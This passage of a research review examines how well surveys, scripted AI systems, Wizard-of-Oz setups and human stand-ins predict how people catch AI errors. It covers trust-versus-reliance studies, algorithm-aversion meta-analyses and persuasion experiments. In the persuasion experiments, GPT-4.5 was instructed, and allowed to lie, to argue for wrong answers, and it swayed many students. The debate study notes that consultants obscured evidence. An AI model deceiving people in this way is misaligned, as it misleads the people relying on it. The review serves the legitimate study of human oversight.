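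The average invitation rates were fairly close, at 54 per cent for the real applications and 59 per cent in the survey. This reverses the Swiss pattern, in which the best survey estimated the effects accurately but not the level. The two German rates are not strictly comparable, however, because the survey also included applicants with a lower school certificate.

Möller and Petzold review 16 validation studies in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* and attribute such differences to social norms and to how demanding the behaviour is. When the behaviour is easy or norms are weak, vignettes often identify what drives it but overstate how common it is. When norms are strong and the behaviour is demanding, vignettes get both wrong. Casting a ballot takes a voter almost no effort, whereas an interview takes up an employer's time. Professional use of AI is probably more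 like interviewing, because most doctors and lawyers know they are supposed to check a model's output, and checking is slow. If so, a vignette study about checking AI may get even the direction of an effect wrong. The domains the review lists include hiring, corporate compliance and digital privacy, but not oversight of AI.

### Trusting one system and catching more errors with another

A questionnaire after a task avoids some of these problems because people have used the system they are rating. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether such ratings predict performance. Their scripted AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. It misjudged a quarter of the 24 plates. For half the plates it justified its judgement with photographs of four similar meals, and for the other half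 with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. A wrong list might include bacon when the plate held beets.

In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use this kind of proxy task to test whether people understand a system. In the other experiment, people made their own judgments about the plates, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations and explanations.

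| | Photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when judging the plates (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The ranking by trust reversed between the two tasks. In the first group, 62 per cent also said they would prefer the AI with photographs if they had to judge the fat content themselves. Among people who did have to judge it, 63 per cent preferred the AI with ingredient lists.

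A designer who relied on trust ratings from the real task would also have made the wrong choice. People trusted the ingredient lists more than the photographs, but caught 15 percentage points fewer errors with them. Because each question had only two possible answers, a correct judgement on a plate the AI got wrong counts as a catch, and a wrong judgement on a plate it got right counts as a false alarm. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the group averages, was about 1.1 with photographs and 0.8 with ingredient lists. The photographs therefore seem to have made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, as well as more willing to reject the AI's advice.

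Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People found the ingredient lists harder to think through than the photographs. The prediction task forced them to think about the explanations, and they preferred the photographs. When they judged the plates themselves, they could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and a list may have made the AI look more competent.

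The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But each person saw only about three errors with each kind of explanation, and the catch rates may include some guesses, since people without the AI were right only 46 per cent of the time. Both experiments used the same scripted AI, so the reversal came from what people had to do with the system, and a live model would not have prevented it.

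In a third study, eleven people judged the plates while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skipped. Most of the eleven were graduate students, so the different sample could also explain the result. The 16 people in Kim and colleagues' first study also thought aloud while using ChatGPT, so they too may have examined its answers more closely than usual.

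### Preferred advisers and persuasive advice

People's preferences for human or machine advice can also be a poor guide to how they use it. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies of geopolitical forecasting in which people said which source they preferred and received advice they could use to revise their forecasts. People preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid of the two on either subject. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

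*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that people in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, whatever the source of the advice, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average.

Preferences might matter more when people have to seek advice out. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two further forecasting experiments, in which participants chose an adviser before they saw any advice. They tended to choose hybrid human–algorithm advice when it was available, but they revised their forecasts similarly whichever source they chose, and having the hybrid option did not make them more accurate. A survey of preferences could therefore help a company estimate how many staff will open an optional AI tool, but it would be of little use for predicting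 how they will treat the output.

The choice of measure can change conclusions about what causes aversion to algorithms. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2025) examined conflicting findings about feedback, meaning information about how forecasts turned out. In earlier studies, feedback shifted people's preference from algorithms to human judgement when they forecast from a set of cues, but studies in which people extended a series of past values found the opposite. The first group of studies had asked which forecast people preferred, while the second had measured how they used advice. When Harvey and De Baets asked about preferences in the task with past values, the conflict disappeared.

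How much people rely on an AI's advice also depends on what they compare it with. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from another person, but less so when the alternative was their own estimate. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Someone who oversees an AI usually weighs its output against their own judgement, and a question about human and machine advisers doesn't cover that comparison.

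### Lower trust, similar editing

The forecasting studies used short numerical advice, whereas *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) used longer written drafts. The researchers looked for a gap between people's trust in a language model and their reliance on it. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft summarised all four papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. As they worked, participants could question the model in their own words or choose from a bank of questions with pre-generated answers. The drafts were therefore replayed output, the chat was partly live, and any errors came from the model itself.

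Everyone used two interfaces. The baseline linked sentences in the model's answers to passages in the papers, much as commercial chatbots do. The other, PaperTrail, split each answer into claims, matched them with claims in the papers, and marked any that had no support. It also showed what the answer had left out.

Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the baseline and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a *d* of 0.44. Reliance barely moved, from 0.73 to 0.75, and the difference was well within chance. The researchers calculated reliance from the edits:

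reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version).

The score does not count changes to common words such as "the" or changes from one form of a word to another. A score of 1 means the participant left the draft alone, and 0.75 means the edits amounted to a quarter of the words.

This score does not measure how many errors people catch. Suppose a draft has 200 counted words and two false claims. One person checks everything and corrects both claims by replacing four words, which gives a reliance of 0.98. Another person dislikes the style, replaces 60 words and leaves both claims in place, which gives a reliance of 0.70. The careful checker would score as more reliant. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people find errors without changing how much they edited, or it could have only made them uneasy. The study did not count the errors participants corrected,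 so its results fit both possibilities.

The sample was also small. With 26 people, a paired comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the standardised difference is about 0.57 or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in editing. The small sample also makes a second result uncertain. With the baseline, people who trusted the model more also edited less, with a correlation of 0.57 between trust and reliance, but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. The approximate 95 per cent intervals for these correlations, 0.23 to 0.78 and −0.34 to 0.44, overlap, so it is uncertain whether PaperTrail weakened the link. The baseline correlation does suggest that trust can help predict reliance when people use a familiar kind of interface.

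Time pressure may explain why distrust did not lead to more editing. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and over half the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because they had completed the tasks quickly without using the system's features. The exclusion makes sense for a test of an interface, but at work some of those people would accept a draft without reading it.

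### Two meta-analyses of aversion to AI

Much of the research on attitudes to AI concerns algorithm aversion. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes two senses of the term. In the strict sense, people prefer human judgement even though algorithms generally do better. In the softer sense, they prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about which performs better. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, offer evidence on whether this preference is as strong in behaviour as in attitudes.

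Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). They conclude that the effects shrink as studies get closer to real-world conditions, but the separate comparisons of study features in the table give this little support. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the feature had no effect.

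| Feature of the study | Average *d* with it | Average *d* without it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Incentives tied to participants' choices | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Took place in the field | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Showed more than text | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

Aversion was weaker with the first two features and stronger with the last two, but no difference was statistically significant. A combination of features could still show a trend that the single comparisons miss. The data are also too thin to rule out large differences, since only 67 of the 440 effects involved measured behaviour and only 21 came from the field. For behaviour, the 95 per cent interval runs from slightly more aversion than in other studies to almost none.

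*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 442 effects from 82,078 people and averages them separately by context. People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans (*d* = −0.50). The preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.

One analysis tentatively suggests that people's behaviour is more favourable to AI than their stated attitudes, while the other finds it less favourable. Both results would follow if behaviour were closer to neutral than attitudes are. People may express a clear liking or dislike of AI in a questionnaire, then respond mostly to the content of the advice when they have a decision to make, as they did in the forecasting studies.

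Measurement error could produce the same pattern. A noisy measure increases the spread of scores, which lowers the standardised effect:

observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability,

where reliability here means the consistency of the measure, from 0 to 1. If the true effect is 0.40, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 will show about 0.38, while a single choice with a reliability of 0.5 will show about 0.28. Behaviour would look closer to indifference even if the underlying preference were equally strong.

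The mix of tasks may also contribute to the gap between attitudes and behaviour. Suppose aversion is −0.10 in forecasting and −0.40 in medicine, for attitudes and behaviour alike. If forecasting supplies 80 per cent of the behavioural effects but 40 per cent of the attitudinal ones, and medicine supplies the rest, the average will be −0.16 for behaviour and −0.28 for attitudes. Averaging across the tasks would then show a gap that exists within neither task. The two meta-analyses seem to have drawn on different evidence. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation was more pronounced for robots than for algorithms.

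Neither analysis provides much evidence about current language models. The articles listed in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* date from 2022 or earlier, and those analysed by Zehnle and colleagues end in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Aversion had already weakened by then, averaging −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, people's judgements of AI's competence showed no aversion.

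A more basic problem is that aversion to AI and detection of its errors are different quantities. An aversion study compares how people respond to a human and to an AI, often when both give the same advice, and the advice doesn't need to contain any errors. The invented figures below describe two reviewers who use an AI that is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
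|---|---|---|
| Follows human advice | 60% | 60% |
| Follows AI advice overall | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the AI when it is right | 50% | 60% |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 50% | 10% |

Both reviewers follow the AI 10 percentage points less often than they follow a human, so they would get the same score in an aversion study. The first catches half of the AI's errors and rejects half of its correct answers, which is no better than tossing a coin. The second catches 90 per cent of the errors and rejects 40 per cent of the correct answers. To tell the two apart, researchers have to record people's decisions about outputs already known to be right or wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues did with plates of food.

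## Simulated systems compared with working ones

The AI that judged plates of food for Buçinca and colleagues was a script, so the rates at which people caught its errors are evidence about oversight of a working system only if people treat the two alike. Researchers can test this by changing what runs the system while keeping its description the same, or by changing only the description.

### A tutor with and without a hidden person

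*Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013) used the first method on a spoken physics tutor. The tutor asked questions in a synthetic voice, and university students answered aloud. In one experiment, a hidden person marked the answers of 21 students as right or wrong. In another, software did the marking for 25 students. The rest of the tutor was the same, and nobody told the first group about the hidden person.

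The result comes from an earlier generation of technology. The software got about one word in five wrong and misjudged 13 per cent of answers. In 72 per cent of those errors, it marked a correct answer wrong, which could send the student into remedial questions. Thomason and Litman therefore compared the two groups separately on each of 111 questions, using 10 measures of voice, such as pitch and pauses, and 69 categories of words.

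At least one measure differed significantly on 61 of the questions, which accounted for 67 per cent of the students' answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 79 independent measures each have a 5 per cent chance of differing by luck, the chance of at least one difference is 1 − 0.95⁷⁹, or about 98 per cent. The real figure is lower because the measures overlap and short answers contain few kinds of words. Thomason and Litman also discarded measures that differed between two random groups of students, but this removes only some of the chance findings.

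The consistent direction of the differences is more convincing. On all 10 questions where the share of pronouns differed, it was higher with the hidden person. Asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students with the hidden person answered "they are opposite" and three just said "opposite". With the software, two gave the full sentence and eight the single word. Yet answers to the software lasted longer on 18 of the 19 questions where duration differed, often because students spoke slowly and loudly. One spent almost four seconds on the word "yes". A simple classifier also told the two groups' answers apart better than always guessing the larger group on 21 of 97 questions, when chance alone would produce about five.

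Both groups had the same reason to think they were talking to a machine, so Thomason and Litman suspect that accuracy made the difference. Students who expected the software to mishear them gave it short, careful answers. A hidden person can simulate a system poorly by being too accurate. Thomason and Litman suggest having this person, the wizard, make deliberate mistakes, which scripted studies of oversight already do. But this only helps if those mistakes affect people the way the real system's mistakes would.

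*Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) is a larger and more recent comparison, based on conversations in Japanese with ERICA, a humanlike android. In 209 sessions ERICA listened to people talk about subjects such as food and travel, and in 73 it gave them a practice job interview. ERICA ran autonomously in some sessions, while in others a hidden operator spoke through it and participants believed it was autonomous. The comparison has a serious confound, because the operators used their own voices and the autonomous system used a synthetic one. People may have been responding to the voice, to what it said, or to both.

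People laughed more with the operator in both settings. Other differences changed direction. For example, people spoke in longer stretches with the operator when ERICA listened, but in shorter ones during the interview. Almost every difference was statistically significant, partly because Elmers and colleagues tested tens of thousands of short stretches of speech as if they were independent, although each person supplied many of them. The differences were small. In the listening sessions, *d* was about 0.08 for the length of a stretch and about 0.2 for speaking rate.

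The controls given to the hidden operator, or wizard, can also change the results. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) had 25 people discuss ethical dilemmas with a robot head that a wizard ran in three ways. In the first, the wizard read an automatic transcript of the user's speech and pressed buttons to play prepared lines. In the second, the wizard could also hear the user. In the third, the wizard wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely, while the robot copied the wizard's gaze and facial expressions. Users preferred the robot in the third condition and felt more social presence. The first condition produced the longest silences. The study didn't include an autonomous robot, so it doesn't show which condition came closest to one. The prepared lines also came largely from ChatGPT, with manual revision, so a wizard study can include text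 written by a language model.

### Robots on a screen and in a smoky corridor

Robots that guide people out of burning buildings are hard to test realistically, so researchers have compared several kinds of simulation. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, asked people what a robot was telling them to do, such as go left or turn around. Sixty-four people watched animations of a virtual robot, 64 watched videos of a real robot, and 48 stood in front of the real robot. Each person saw one robot design give four instructions.

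| Robot's way of giving instructions | Understood, virtual | Understood, video | Understood, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 41% | 33% | 41% |
| Sign on a tablet | 100% | 97% | Not tested |
| Two moving arms | 83% | 80% | 56% |
| Arms and sign | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Only the robot with arms and no sign differed significantly between settings, and most of that gap came from one instruction. When the robot told people in the building to turn around, many decided it meant something else because they had their backs to a wall and saw no way out behind them. Robinette and colleagues treat this as an accident of the location. The other figures are close, but each comes from about 64 answers by 16 people. With samples this small, the gap between 41 and 33 per cent could reflect a true difference of more than 20 points or no difference at all.

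The video also made a small green light on the robot's base look bright, though it was dim in person. Some viewers who couldn't make sense of the robot's movements took the light as a signal to go forward, while people who could see the arms move ignored it. Participants in a scripted chatbot study might also read meaning into a typing delay or a logo when they can judge little from the answer itself.

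Understanding an instruction is easier to simulate than deciding whether to obey it. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) reports an online experiment in which people had to find their way out of a virtual office building in two rounds. Before each round, they chose whether to use a guide robot. When the robot guided them badly, 53 per cent reported less trust, as did 50 per cent in a version presented as an emergency. Reported trust correlated at 0.75 with the choice to use the robot, far above the 0.28 correlation between willingness to donate data and actual donation. In the robot experiment, people answered about a choice they had just made.

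The same group then staged an emergency in a real building. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 participants followed a robot to a room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. Minutes later, artificial smoke set off an alarm, and all 26 followed the robot's directions. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had entered through.

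The lower overreliance in the online experiment may not be due to the screen alone, because the situation also differed. The online participants decided before they set off, without smoke around them, whereas those in the building met the robot as they opened the door. The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* isolates the effect of the screen better by comparing an earlier physical evacuation with a virtual-reality copy that had a matched building and the same sequence of events. Exit choice, evacuation time and trust in the robot were all similar in the two versions. A simulation can therefore come close to a physical experiment when it reproduces the decision people face.

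A hidden researcher controlled the robot in the smoke-filled building, so that experiment was itself a Wizard-of-Oz study. These comparisons show how vivid a simulation needs to be, but not whether people would have acted differently with a robot that chose its own route.

### The largest pooled comparison

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It sorted the AIs into deep learning models, simpler "shallow" models and Wizard-of-Oz systems, following a survey by Lai and colleagues. Lai and colleagues warned that unrealistic simulations may give less valid results. The table gives Hedges' *g* with 95 per cent intervals. A positive number means people with AI did better than the comparison.

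| Type of AI | Number of effects | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard-of-Oz | 65 | 0.82 [0.56, 1.09] | −0.15 [−0.64, 0.35] |
| Deep | 198 | 0.60 [0.45, 0.75] | −0.02 [−0.27, 0.24] |
| Shallow | 107 | 0.58 [0.42, 0.75] | −0.59 [−0.85, −0.33] |

All three types of AI helped people do better than they did alone. The benefit looks largest for Wizard-of-Oz systems, but it did not differ significantly by type. The gap between Wizard-of-Oz systems and deep models, roughly calculated from their intervals, is 0.22, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.52. Wizard-of-Oz systems may therefore help people as much as deep models do, or nearly twice as much.

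In the last column, the type of AI did make a significant difference (*p* = 0.026). Only the shallow models' average is clearly below zero, meaning that people who used them did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report pairwise tests, but the same rough calculation gives a clear gap between deep and shallow models (0.57, from 0.21 to 0.93) and no clear gap between Wizard-of-Oz systems and deep models (−0.13, from −0.68 to 0.42). The significant result therefore mainly reflects a difference between two kinds of working model.

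These experiments were not randomly assigned to use a script or a model, so other features may explain differences between the two, most obviously the AI's accuracy relative to people. Scripts could well be more accurate, because experimenters choose how often they are right. When the AI alone was better than people alone, it improved their performance by 0.74 on average, compared with 0.40 when people were better. Suppose the scripted AIs were always better than people and the deep models were better in 60 per cent of cases. The expected benefit would then be 0.74 for scripted AIs and 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.60 for deep models, a gap of 0.14 even if people treated the two identically.

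The task also affects how well people work with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with 73 per cent accuracy for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was more than either alone. If scripted studies had used more tasks like bird classification, scripted AI would have looked better for collaboration than working models. The meta-analysis tested each feature in a separate regression, so its figures for type of AI are not adjusted for task or accuracy.

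Studies also appear to have been more likely to be published if AI improved people's performance. This could inflate the measured gains over people working without AI, and more so for one type of AI if its studies were smaller. The tests showed no such bias when people working with AI were compared with the better of the person or the AI alone.

Even if people performed equally well with simulated and working systems, they could catch different shares of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. One group accepts all its correct answers and catches 20 per cent of its errors, for an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 per cent. A second group accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers and catches 60 per cent of its errors, which also gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent. The two groups would have the same accuracy in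 the meta-analysis, although the second catches three times as many errors.

The search for studies ended in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. About nine in ten of the effects came from decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, and only 34 came from open-ended creation tasks. The pooled comparison therefore provides little evidence about people who check a language model's prose.

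### People standing in for stronger models

Some research on AI oversight uses people to imitate models more skilled than those available. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered hard reading-comprehension questions without seeing the passage. In a debate, two experts who had the passage argued for different answers, one of them correct, and could show the judge short quotations. In a consultancy, one expert argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. With people as the experts, judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

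The researchers also used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the expert. Judges did better with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, but worse with a human consultant than with a GPT-4 consultant. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore smaller with GPT-4 than the 10 points measured with people. A developer who relied only on the human results would have expected too much from debate with GPT-4.

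Michael and colleagues attribute the difference to skill, and their analysis of the judges' mistakes supports this. They trace 46 per cent of the errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater would make less often. They trace 52 per cent of the errors in human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do better. If they are right, people are a good substitute for a model of similar skill but a misleading one for a weaker or stronger model. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the human results may now be closer to what a current model would produce, or may even understate the gap between debate and consultancy. People and models can also differ in other ways, such as which arguments they think of and how fluently they write, and comparing one group of people with one model can't separate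 the effects of these differences from those of skill.

### What people believe about the system

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that helps because patients expect it to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect by telling people about AI help that did not exist. In their first experiment, 369 people solved word puzzles online. The researchers told one group that an AI would read their faces through a webcam and adjust the difficulty, a second that an AI would adjust it according to their mistakes, and a third that they would have no help. The puzzles did not adapt, and their difficulty was the same for all three groups.

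Both descriptions raised people's expectations of how well they would do, but neither had a significant effect on their error rate. A second experiment compared the webcam story with no help, and each of its 100 participants experienced both. They rated their performance more highly when they thought the AI was helping, but their errors again didn't change significantly. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this doesn't show that expecting help made them better, since good puzzle solvers may have expected to do well.

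In scripted studies of oversight, this is a stronger reason to doubt questionnaires than measures of behaviour. Suppose people rate their performance at 3.0 out of 5 with no AI, 3.6 with a sham AI and 3.8 with a working one. Without the sham, the working system would appear to raise ratings by 0.8, although 0.6 of that came from how it was described. Kosch and colleagues recommend using a sham as a control, but they found only four studies outside medicine that did so when they searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research.

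The null result for errors offers researchers only limited reassurance, because the puzzle solvers had no advice to follow. When an AI gives answers, a belief that it is capable can directly affect performance by leading people to accept wrong ones. Inflated expectations can also lead to harsher judgments. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had read good reviews of an unenjoyable game rated it more harshly because it disappointed them. Similarly, a crude mistake by a script introduced as "an advanced AI" might provoke more distrust than the same mistake by a familiar chatbot.

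Researchers can test whether believing a model is live affects how often people catch its errors. They show all participants the same recorded answers, but tell half that a live model is producing them and half that they are recordings. If the two groups catch errors at different rates, the belief has an effect. If catch rates also differ between recordings and a live model when both are described the same way, that difference must come from something else, such as delays, wording or the chance to reply.

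### When people suspect the set-up

Participants may also doubt the description and suspect that a person is typing, that the answers are prewritten, or that the researchers planted mistakes. The last suspicion matters most for catch rates, because people who think they are being tested on finding errors will look for them. It can arise even with a live model, since participants may guess what the researchers are studying.

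Researchers can use a cover story to keep participants from suspecting the deception. In the smoke experiment, they did not tell the volunteers the study's true purpose and gave them a survey and a magazine article to occupy them before the alarm. Researchers can also check for suspicion at the end. They usually start with an open question, such as what the participant thinks the study was about, then ask whether anything seemed odd. They ask directly whether the participant doubted that the AI was real only after that, because asking it first would plant the idea. Even so, some people will claim afterwards to have seen through the deception, and others will hide their doubts to avoid spoiling the study.

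Researchers often exclude participants who were suspicious, which can distort the catch rate because noticing a planted error can itself make people suspicious. Suppose 100 people each see one error and 50 catch it. If 20 of those who caught it and 5 of those who missed it become suspicious, excluding all 25 leaves 30 catches among 75 people, and the catch rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Keeping everyone can instead inflate the rate, since some people may have caught the error only because they already suspected a trick.

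Excluding suspicious participants is a bigger problem when a study compares interventions. If a warning above the answers makes people suspicious as well as careful, the exclusion removes more people from the warning group, and the two groups are no longer comparable. Asking about suspicion before the first error avoids part of this problem, but the question itself may make people more wary. It is safer to set the exclusion rule before seeing the data and to report results with and without the exclusions.

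Researchers also need to compare a script's suspicion rate with a live model's. If 15 per cent of people who use a script doubt that it is a real AI, and 14 per cent of people who use a live model doubt that too, the script is about as convincing as the live model. One participant in the conformity experiment showed that strange answers don't always lead people to suspect deception. Researchers can compare the two groups without excluding anyone if they randomly assign people to a script or a live model and give both groups the same description and suspicion questions.

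## Fixed advice compared with live conversation

A catch rate measured with a script applies to a live model only if the model's replies to questions and objections don't change how often people accept wrong advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance on an adviser changes over repeated conversations, one of which directly compared fixed advice with live conversation.

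### Advisers with good and bad records

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). The questions were hard enough that people in the first experiment got only 49 per cent right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

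In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It wrote its replies live, but the researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie, so it was a steered model. The first four discussions gave it a track record. A helpful adviser defended the correct answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two and an unhelpful adviser in none. Each type of adviser agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth discussion the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers counted participants as persuaded if they switched to its answer.

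In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every discussion. On the fifth question, the helpful adviser persuaded 95 per cent of them, the mixed adviser 80 per cent and the unhelpful adviser 61 per cent. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same discussions but never saw the correct answers. The helpful adviser then persuaded 90 per cent, the mixed adviser 88 per cent and the unhelpful adviser 89 per cent, so giving four wrong answers in a row did not make the unhelpful adviser less persuasive.

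These rates are high partly because the fifth question was one each student had felt very unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the students in the first experiment would have switched answers by chance. Even so, the results show another gap between trust and reliance. Students who had seen the correct answers rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most followed its advice on the fifth question.

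### A conversation and a one-line hint

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to a helpful or an unhelpful adviser, to feedback or none, and to a conversation or a hint. The hint, labeled "The LLM Assistant says:", was one sentence stating which answer was correct. It gave no reasons, and students could not reply.

The researchers also changed the fifth question to the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent. The adviser always defended the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded was overrelying on it. The catch rate is therefore 100 per cent minus the figure in the table. Each of the eight groups had between 39 and 61 people.

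| Adviser's record | Persuaded by conversation | Persuaded by hint | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, with feedback | 67% | 25% | 42 |
| Unhelpful, with feedback | 21% | 6% | 15 |
| Helpful, no feedback | 38% | 19% | 19 |
| Unhelpful, no feedback | 48% | 16% | 32 |
| All groups | 42% | 17% | 25 |

The overall catch rate was 83 per cent with the hint and 58 per cent in conversation, so an experiment that used only the hint would have overestimated how often people catch errors in conversation. The researchers planted the wrong answers in both formats, so a difference between planted and natural errors cannot explain the gap. For the same reason, the experiment does not measure how often people catch mistakes that a model makes unprompted.

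Jones and colleagues analysed the results in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability that the adviser persuades someone. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of persuasion by about 2.7. The intervals in the next table are calculated from the published coefficients and their *z*-values.

| Comparison | People | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation against hint | 420 | 1.44 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
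| Helpful against unhelpful record, in conversation with feedback | 106 | 2.50 | 1.3 to 3.7 |
| Helpful against unhelpful record, in conversation without feedback | 97 | −0.43 | −1.3 to 0.5 |
| Extra value of a helpful record with feedback, in conversation | 203 | 2.87 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Extra value of a helpful record in conversation over hints, with feedback | 209 | 0.48 | −1.2 to 2.1 |

With feedback, a helpful track record raised persuasion in both formats, by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 points with hints. Without feedback, it made no clear difference in either. The researchers conclude that people may have learned whether the adviser's answer was worth following, which they could do as well from a hint as from a conversation.

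It is less clear whether the effect was the same size in conversation as with hints. The last coefficient in the table is not statistically significant, but its interval is very wide. At one end, a helpful record multiplies the odds of persuasion eight times as much in conversation as with hints, and at the other end less than a third as much. In percentage points, the two effects differ by 27, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 5 to 50. Odds and percentage points give different impressions partly because the unhelpful hint persuaded only 6 per cent of people, which left little room for a bad record to lower the rate further.

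For oversight, the effect of feedback on the catch rate for each adviser matters more than the comparison between advisers. When the adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions, feedback raised the catch rate on the fifth from 52 to 79 per cent in conversation, and from 84 to 94 per cent with hints. When the adviser had been right on all four, feedback lowered the catch rate for its first mistake from 62 to 33 per cent in conversation, but only from 81 to 75 per cent with hints.

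The conversation also contained arguments, while the hint had none, so the 25-point gap combines the effect of hearing reasons with the effect of live exchange. Recorded reasons alone made an AI more influential in the moral dilemmas that Venerina and colleagues used. The label may have mattered too. The hint came from an "LLM Assistant", while the instructions in the first experiment called the conversational model only "an advisor", and the researchers list no change to that wording in the third experiment.

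### Correct and incorrect advice

The two formats differed most in whether correct advice persuaded more people than wrong advice. This can be compared only on the first four questions, where some of the advisers who disagreed with the student were right. On the fifth, the advice was always wrong. Without feedback, conversation persuaded 81 per cent of students when the adviser was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Hints persuaded 25 per cent when they were right and 32 per cent when they were wrong. For each format, the catch rate is the share of students who rejected wrong advice, and the false alarm rate is the share who rejected correct advice.

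| | Conversation | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (catch rate) | 52% | 68% |
| Correct advice rejected (false alarm rate) | 19% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.4 | −0.6 |

People caught more errors with the hint only because they rejected most hints, including three-quarters of the correct ones. In conversation, they were far more willing to accept advice but also better at telling good advice from bad. Reporting only the catch rate would have made the hint look safer than conversation.

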